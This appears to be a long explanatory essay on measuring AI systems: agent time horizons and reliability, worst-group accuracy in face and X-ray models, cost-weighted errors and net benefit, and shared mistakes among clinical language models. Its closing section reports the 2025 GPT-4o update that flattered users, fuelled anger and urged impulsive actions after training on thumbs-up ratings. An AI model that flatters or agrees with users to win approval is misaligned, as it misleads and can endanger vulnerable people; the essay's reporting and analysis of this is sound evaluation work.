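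*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. It put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In August 2025, GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026.

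The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 was near the limit of what the test could measure. The test contained few long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. Anthropic has since released stronger models. METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update that adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

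Two outside checks suggest that the trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. One of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026) questioned the shape of METR's curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a model's chance of success barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, requiring slightly more reliability could also cut its horizon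 from 30 minutes to 2. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is within that range.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Most businesses would not accept 80% success, let alone 50%. Estimating the horizon at 99% requires a rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. The simplest is the constant-hazard model, which assumes that the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal error in every minute of the task, measured in human time. If the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is h, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h).

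The half-life h is then the 50% horizon, and the horizon at any other success rate s is h × log₂(1/s). The horizon is 32% of the half-life at 80% success, 15% at 90% and 1.45% at 99%. The table applies this formula to GPT-5 and compares the results with a logistic curve drawn through METR's two published figures.

| Required success rate | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
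| 80% | 44 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min |
| 99% | 2 min | 30 seconds |

In either case, a model that can do an afternoon's work half the time reaches 99% reliability only on very short tasks. On the half-life model, the 99% horizon must double about six times to reach today's 50% horizon. That would take about three and a half years if it doubles every seven months, or about two years if it doubles every four months, the pace reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 99% rows are extrapolations. Checking them would require many runs and almost no faulty tasks, because a model can't score above 99% on a test in which 1% of the tasks are broken.

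The half-life model has the merit of explaining with one number why success falls as tasks get longer, just as a fixed accuracy per part explains why success is lower for answers with more parts. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random as models reason for longer, which also fits the idea that failures are accidental slips, though it doesn't show that slips happen at a constant rate.

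The numbers fit the constant-hazard model less well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR's figure was 25. Fithian's flat stretch, where 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult, is a bigger problem. With a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks should succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones.

One explanation for the 25 minutes is that some tasks have a higher hazard than others. If each task's hazard is constant, the overall success rate drops quickly at first, as the agent fails the high-hazard tasks, and then more slowly. A mixture like this always puts the 80% horizon at or below 32% of the 50% horizon. So the half-life model could hold for each task without holding for the average. The same curve would appear if agents became less likely to fail as they got further into a task, so we can't tell from the horizons alone which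 is happening.

Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, whereas the simple model treats every error as fatal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Suppose an agent makes one error an hour. If it fixes none of them, its half-life is 42 minutes. If it fixes 90%, the half-life is 6.9 hours, and at 95% it is 13.9 hours. A modest improvement in fixing errors can therefore double the horizon, even if the agent makes as many errors as before.

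The half-life model is consistent with this kind of repair, since a constant chance of repair leaves a constant, smaller hazard. The model no longer fits if the chance of repair changes during the task, for example because the agent finds most of its mistakes when it runs the tests at the end, or because an early mistake causes others that are harder to undo.

An agent can fix only the mistakes it notices, and mistakes are easier to notice in code that has tests than in a research plan. METR's November update included tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports. Half-lives measured on software with automatic checks are therefore probably too long for jobs where mistakes go unnoticed until much later.

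## Groups hidden inside the average

Suppose a phone company's chatbot answers 97% of questions correctly for 98% of its users, and 40% correctly for the other 2%, who write in a language the model handles badly. Its average accuracy is 0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 40%, or 95.9%. Raising the small group's accuracy from 40% to 90% would add one point to the average. Raising everyone else's from 97% to 98% would add almost as much. A bonus based on the average therefore gives the company's team no reason to help the small group first, even though the chatbot gets most of that group's questions wrong.

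An average limits how badly a large group can fare. If a model's overall error rate is e, a group that makes up a share s of the test can have an error rate of at most e/s, because the group can't have more errors than the whole test. With an average of 95.9%, accuracy can't be below 91.7% for half of the users, or below 58.6% for a tenth of them. But a group smaller than 4.1% of users could get only wrong answers.

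The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among a set of named groups. The chatbot's worst-group accuracy is 40% before the repair and 90% after it.

### Early evidence from faces and X-rays

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. Existing collections of faces contained few women with dark skin, so they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru split into a lighter and a darker half.

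| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits and 61% to 72% of the errors. A breakdown by skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity, because Face++'s 16.5% error rate on darker-skinned faces combines 0.7% for men with 34.5% for women.

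Poor photographs don't fully explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru found that all of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types, were on darker-skinned women. They did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

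The average also depended on who was in the test. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's four error rates had stayed the same with that mix of people, its average accuracy would have been 97.8% instead of 93.7%.

Those products are long out of date, but police in the UK were still using a face-matching system with large gaps between racial groups in 2025. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, official tests at one of the system's lower accuracy settings found false match rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to keep the biased version, complaining that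 a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. In a *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

In medicine, the groups that matter often have no label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for when a category contains unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

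The most worrying example was a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87. A radiologist who went through the missed cases noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

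The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, which was visible in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test. It therefore did worst on patients who had not yet been treated, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

The same problem can occur even when the overall score is nearly perfect. A hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A radiologist had to go back and label the fractures by type to find this out.

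### Training for the worst group

A model that looks for chest drains relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in most of the training data but not in all the cases it has to handle. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a simple example called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of landbirds and waterbirds onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matched the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 pictures showed a waterbird on land.

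A network trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as its training pictures, but only 60.0% on its worst group. It had learned to use the background as a clue to the type of bird.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. If the groups make up shares s₁, s₂, … of the data and have average losses L₁, L₂, …, the overall average is s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + … . The 56 waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2% in that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the largest group loss. This also guards against a change in the mix of groups, because the average loss over any mix can't exceed the loss of its worst group.

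Sagawa and colleagues' training procedure works as follows.

1. Give every group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η is a small constant, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a bigger adjustment if the group's weight is higher.
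5. Go back to step 2.

For example, if two groups started with equal weights and had constant losses of 2.0 and 0.1, with η at 0.01, 100 draws from each group would raise the harder group's weight from 50% to 87%. In practice, the model improves on the harder group as that group's weight rises, so the weights shift more slowly.

On its own, this procedure raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair and the worst group was blond men. The procedure falls short because a large network can memorise its whole training set, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. Training then has no worst group left to favour, even though the model still fails on new pictures.

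Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularisation to limit how closely the models could fit their training data, either by heavily penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. The models still did worse on new pictures from small groups than on the ones they had trained on, so Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant they chose by trial. On Waterbirds, adding this term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

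The table gives each method's results after tuning, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy in brackets. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and words like "never" are a misleading clue.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% (97.0%) | 47.8% (94.9%) | 66.4% (82.8%) |
| Equal sampling from each group | 88.0% (95.1%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 64.8% (81.2%) |
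| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Someone choosing by average accuracy would have picked the ordinary model every time.

### When simple rebalancing does as well

Equal sampling had already achieved most of the gain on two of the three tasks. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, went further and discarded training examples until every group was the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this left 224 of 4,795 pictures. The model trained on them scored 89.1% on its worst group, compared with 87.1% for group DRO, a difference within the margin of error. The two methods were also close on CelebA and on a test of toxic online comments. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where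 it scored 78.0% compared with 68.9%.

Both methods need to know which group each training example belongs to, and these labels are expensive. Idrissi and colleagues found that the labels matter most in the validation set, the held-out data that developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When they made these choices by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can afford only a few group labels should probably use them in the validation set.

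Models may not need special training to do well on their worst group when the data comes in tables, such as income or credit records. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight such datasets. Standard methods that combine many decision trees were trained only to do well on average, yet their worst-group accuracy matched or beat that of the fairness and robustness methods.

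More recent comparisons differ on which method is best. *SAGE* (2026) reports 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for retraining only the last layer of a network on balanced data, and 89.9% for group DRO. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that group DRO usually did better than last-layer retraining, and some other corrections did better still. The ranking seems to depend on the dataset and the tuning, but these methods' advantage over ordinary training is much more consistent.

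### Balancing the wrong groups

Balancing the sexes in the training data does not always fix a model that does worse for women than for men. Researchers tried it on a chest X-ray model with a gap between the sexes, and the gap remained. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as clues to disease, and that men and women in the data differed in how often they had them. Once the test images were balanced for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

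Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, recreated this situation in four image and text datasets. They added a misleading clue that matched the right answer in 95% of the training examples from one group of people and 80% of those from another. Reweighting the two groups can't make the clue useless, because it still matches the answer in 80% to 95% of examples in any mixture of them. Reweighting combinations of clue and answer can lower the match to 50%, which is no better than chance.

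The results were consistent with this reasoning. With no correction, accuracy for the worse-served group of people averaged 70.5%. It was 69.4% after balancing the groups of people, 77.9% after balancing combinations of clue and answer, and 79.2% after balancing combinations of clue, answer and group of people. Balancing randomly chosen groups generally made models worse than no correction did.

So repairing a model may require different groups from measuring it. An evaluator concerned with how a model performs for women should still report accuracy for women, but a developer needs to know why that accuracy is low. Alloula and colleagues knew the cause because they had planted the clue themselves, and they acknowledge that developers rarely know so exactly what is going wrong.

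### Which groups should count?

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024) points out that any model that makes a mistake has a worst-group accuracy of zero for some choice of groups, because its wrong answers can be put in a group of their own. Putting all the answers in one group gives the average. The phone company's chatbot therefore scores 0% if the evaluator groups users' questions by whether it answered them correctly, 40% if they are grouped by language, and 95.9% if they are not grouped at all.

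A worst-group figure is meaningless without a list of the groups and a reason for choosing them that doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator who picks groups after seeing the scores can make almost any model look good or bad. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped faces by skin type because default camera settings suit lighter skin. Sagawa and colleagues grouped examples using a clue they already knew would mislead their models.

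Even sensibly chosen groups can still hide failures, because each group's score is also an average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes tests in which the mix of bird species changed within the minority group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most methods. On CelebA, a method that had done very well on the original test lost about 35% when the composition of the minority group changed.

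Splitting the groups further soon leaves too little data in each one. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a test with 10,000 items would average about ten items per combination. Even the careful hip-fracture study had only 38 subtle fractures. The 90.0% detection rate for these fractures amounts to about four misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

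Judging a model by its lowest group score also makes it look worse than it is when there are many groups with few test items each. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 items per group. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 69%. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of items and a margin of error with each group's score, and retest the lowest-scoring group on new items before concluding much from its score.

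### Searching for weak groups

If nobody knows which groups to check, software can search for sets of similar cases on which a model does unusually badly. Researchers call each set a slice and call the search "slice discovery".

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple way to find hidden groups. They clustered test X-rays by the features the model had computed, then compared the clusters with the highest and lowest error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. The radiologist had also found subsets where the model did poorly in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, but the clusters barely separated those subsets.

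*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore details that seem irrelevant to the answer, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If such a detail defines the weak slice, clustering the network's own features may not reveal it. Hospital records may not help either, since *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the information needed to define such groups is often missing.

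Jain and colleagues estimate how much each training example contributed to each prediction, then look for cases whose predictions depend on a different set of training examples from the rest. They treat these cases as the weak group and remove the training examples that hurt it most. Without group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 81.0% on Waterbirds and from 67.2% to 75.0% on MultiNLI. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a similar rise on Waterbirds, from 57.3% to 80.8%, using a different method to detect the groups. That result comes from a single training run.

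These results are encouraging, but Waterbirds has one strong misleading clue that researchers already know about. In a real search, some slices will look bad by chance. A person still has to work out what the cases in a slice have in common, then test that explanation on cases not used in the search.

### Languages, dialects and patients

People write to language models in many languages, so the languages are obvious groups to check. *HealMed* (2026) is a medical test with 1,000 items in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. Two open models had nearly the same average score across its multiple-choice and logical-inference questions.

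| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over nine languages | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| Six languages with plenty of digital text | 73.9% | 68.5% |
| Thai, Swahili and Zulu | 47.1% | 58.8% |

The last two rows follow from the published averages and gaps (26.8 and 9.7 points). A clinic in Berlin would want Qwen and one in Durban would probably want Gemma, but neither could tell that from the averages. The row for Thai, Swahili and Zulu also averages over unequal groups. On average, the 14 models scored 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 lower in Swahili and 28.9 lower in Zulu.

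The gaps were much smaller for the strongest models. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 points and scored at least 79% on average in the three lower-resource languages. Part of any gap may come from the test itself, since revising the machine translations shifted measured accuracy in Zulu by an average of 5.8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Still, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a similar divide among leading open models, which scored above 88 for translation quality in widely used languages and below 50 in low-resource ones.

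Gaps also appear between dialects of the same language. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that accuracy on MMLU dropped by 7 to 20 points when researchers rewrote questions in Singaporean or African American English. Those figures cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Rewording could only lower the score on those questions, so the figures overstate the gap across all questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that most such tests use synthetic or stylised text, which may not resemble how people write to a chatbot.

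The way patients describe their illness can also affect how well models do. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money troubles and one by family and tradition. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% on the clinical version and 54.6% and 53.1% on the patient versions. In one case, the patient said they did not see phantoms or spirits, yet most of the models chose a form of dementia known for causing hallucinations.

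Telling the models to ignore the patient's style removed only 14% of the gap. Having each model rewrite the story as a clinical note and then answer from the note removed about half. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical one and often contained extra details, so style may not be the only cause. The models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and the voices do not represent real communities.

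Some suspected gaps between groups do not appear in tests. Doctors in the United States have often undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) looked for the same bias in 17 language models. Young and Matthews gave each model cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. In their main comparison, none of 1,386 differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Pain ratings stayed within one point of each other on a ten-point scale.

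The evidence on treatment was weaker. In a smaller study of four of the models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about strong painkillers. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, so they recommend testing each configuration that a hospital uses.

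## Errors that cost far more than others

A model can be equally accurate for every group and still make too many of the most harmful kind of mistake, because accuracy counts all errors equally. If a program that reads scans misses a tumour, the patient may die, whereas a healthy patient who is wrongly flagged has a few worrying days and a second scan.

The usual remedy is to give each kind of error its own cost. Let M be the cost of a miss (failing to act on a real case) and F the cost of a false alarm (acting when nothing is wrong). Then:

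expected cost per case = M × (share of cases that are misses) + F × (share of cases that are false alarms)

If M and F are both 1, the expected cost equals the error rate, so choosing a model by accuracy means treating the two errors as equally bad.

The harm from a miss (M) and the harm from a false alarm (F) also determine when to act. If a patient has the disease with probability p, doing nothing has an expected harm of p × M, and treating has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Treating is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which happens when p is above F / (F + M). That threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful and 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

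Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, apply this to ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between a conservative operation and an advanced one. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so some thought a miss was 19 times as bad as a false alarm and others only 1.5 times.

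### Two programs that change places

The table compares two programs on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms | 20 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 3 | 110 | 110 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 9 | 290 | 140 |

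Program Y finds 25 more ill patients than X and raises 75 more false alarms, or three for each extra ill patient it finds. Y is therefore the better program whenever a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. But X has the higher accuracy no matter how bad a miss is. A program that told all 1,000 patients they were healthy would be 90% accurate, the same as Y, but would miss everyone who was ill.

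X and Y could even be the same model with two different thresholds. A threshold, together with its rates of misses and false alarms, is called an operating point. The ROC curve shows all of a model's operating points by plotting the share of ill patients it catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. The area under that curve is the AUC, the ranking measure from the chest X-ray example. If X and Y are the same model, they have the same AUC, so a hospital can't tell from the AUC which of the two it is getting.

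ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the women would stay in the same order. But no estimate could then exceed 1%, so surgeons who followed a 10% threshold would choose the conservative operation for all 434 women with malignant tumours.

They still defend the AUC against critics who call it misleading when a disease is rare. The AUC measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, which matters because changing the threshold can't improve a poor ranking. But they object to using it to decide whether a model is worth having, and say no AUC is high enough to establish that.

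### Net benefit

For that decision, many medical researchers use net benefit. If t is the threshold, then:

net benefit = (share of patients correctly treated) − (share of patients wrongly treated) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, so at a threshold of 10% each unnecessary operation counts one ninth as much as a necessary one. At that threshold ADNEX correctly flagged 414 women, wrongly flagged 164 and missed 20. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443.

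This number means little until it is compared with the net benefit of giving all 894 women the advanced operation, which is 0.428, or giving it to none of them, which is zero. ADNEX's advantage over giving everyone the operation is only 0.014, and its accuracy of 79% doesn't show what that advantage is worth. It is equivalent to avoiding about 130 unnecessary advanced operations per 1,000 women without missing any more tumours.

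Accuracy can also fall when a model gets better. ADNEX's estimates were too low for these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the estimates, the model caught a larger share of the malignant tumours at the 10% threshold but also raised more false alarms, so its accuracy fell.

People disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends plotting a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. ADNEX did better than both operating on everyone and operating on no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians could all agree to use it even though they disagreed about the harms. If two models' curves cross within the range, someone has to decide how harmful each error is in order to choose between them.

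### Dangerous answers on a radiology test

A language model can be wrong in more than two ways, so someone has to judge how bad each wrong answer would be. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. Before any model was tested, a radiologist labelled each of the 865 answer options, marking as high-risk those that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if acted on. A third of the options were high-risk.

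One question describes a newborn girl with scimitar syndrome, a malformation of the lung veins. Two of the three wrong answers are high-risk, because one would call for an urgent surgical assessment and the other for a different operation. The third names an overlapping condition and would not change her treatment, but all three score zero on accuracy.

Wind and colleagues tested 34 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, MedGemma, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-OSS families. Each model answered every question under six conditions, which differed in the information provided with the question. The last column of the table shows the number of dangerous answers that a model consistently repeated when asked the same question again, usually 20 times.

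| Information given | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take in | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Passages from a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report that an AI agent compiled from the same website | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's note plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
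| A radiologist's note ("clean evidence") | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The radiologist's notes reduced high-risk errors the most, from 12.0% to 2.6%. But the radiologist wrote them knowing the right answers, so 2.6% is a best case that a hospital should not expect to reach by adding a search tool.

The agent's report is the clearest case of accuracy improving while safety got worse. Compared with the plain passages, it raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but high-risk errors also rose slightly and confident dangerous errors rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. The rise in high-risk errors is between one and two questions per model, so it could easily be chance. The rise in confident errors is larger, at four or five questions.

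Other comparisons are less striking than they look. The distracting sentence raised high-risk errors by about a third while lowering accuracy by only 1.6 points, but errors of all kinds also rose by 27%, from 5.9% to 7.5%. Much of the contrast comes from comparing a change in proportion with a change in points. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of all errors in every condition, so on average, models that made fewer mistakes also made fewer dangerous ones. Accuracy was a fair guide to the big differences between conditions.

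The average score was a worse guide for choosing between two good models. With the distracting sentence, Mistral-Large-3 scored 94.9% and made seven high-risk errors, while Qwen-3-32B scored 93.9% and made three. A hospital that considers dangerous errors much worse than harmless ones would prefer Qwen on these figures, but it would want a longer test before relying on a difference of four errors.

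The labels are also uncertain. The first radiologist marked 33% of the options as high-risk, while a second, who could not see those labels, marked 69%. The second radiologist marked 269 of the 289 options the first had marked, so they disagreed mainly about which other options were high-risk. Under the second radiologist's labels, the high-risk error rates would almost certainly be higher in every condition.

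### When the models agree on the wrong answer

When the models had no extra information, 15 questions, or 7.5% of the test, accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors. Each of these questions drew a high-risk answer from more than half of the models. On the worst, a question about a child's brain scan, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk answer.

(The answer key itself may be wrong here, since 22 models still made a high-risk error on that question after reading a note written to support the official answer.)

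Using agreement between models as a safety check assumes that different models will rarely make the same mistake. Wind and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were wrong on 20%, 17% and 12% of the questions when they had no extra information. All three gave the same wrong answer on 14 questions, or 7%. If their errors were independent, all three would have been wrong together on about one question, or 0.4%.

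The weakest of the three was right on only 80% of questions, so all three can't have agreed on the right answer more often than that. At least 8% of their unanimous answers were therefore wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been under 1%. A majority vote did worse than DeepSeek-R1 alone. The vote scored 85.5%, with high-risk errors on 7.5% of questions, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.4%, with high-risk errors on 5.5%.

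Giving all the models the same source can make the problem worse. In the condition with the agent's report, every model read the same report on a given question. On one chest question, 28 of the 34 models made a high-risk error with no extra information, 6 did after reading the passages from the website, and all 34 did after reading the agent's report. Comparing the models' answers would not have exposed the error, because they all agreed.

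Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. On a scale where 100% means a model always gives the same answer, the models averaged 94.9% when they were right and 87.8% when they made a high-risk error. A hospital that sent only the inconsistent answers to a radiologist would therefore miss many of the high-risk errors.

Disagreement between models is still a good reason to call in a person, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Its value depends on how often those models fail together, which a hospital has to measure on its own cases. The second opinion should come from someone or something that doesn't share the first one's sources, such as a radiologist looking at the scan. Wind and colleagues suggest testing any proposed fix directly on the questions that most models get dangerously wrong.

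### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Errors in ordinary conversation also differ in how much harm they do, even when a user might give them all a thumbs-up. A chatbot that flatters someone about a poem does little harm, but one that agrees with someone who has stopped sleeping and believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may do serious harm.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had done well in most of the company's tests before release. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it, based on aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences.

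Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The problem came partly from training. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

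Averaging was only part of the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so there was no sycophancy score for an average to hide. The company did have a warning from its testers, but it gave more weight to the average user's approval.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users. At that size, at least 1.2 million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and at least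 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These counts cover people who show signs of distress, not people ChatGPT has harmed. They are also rough, because software has to find the conversations, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. When real cases are this rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If one user in 10,000 is in danger and a detector wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 100 safe users for each one in danger.

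Even so, these users have little effect on an average. If ChatGPT went from treating everyone in the first group well to treating all of them badly, the share of weekly users it treated well would fall by 0.15 percentage points. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 people from this group. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the change only if the evaluators had defined these users as a separate group.

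OpenAI changed its release process after both episodes. After withdrawing the sycophantic version, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when trials with users look good. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October it added emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to the tests for future models.

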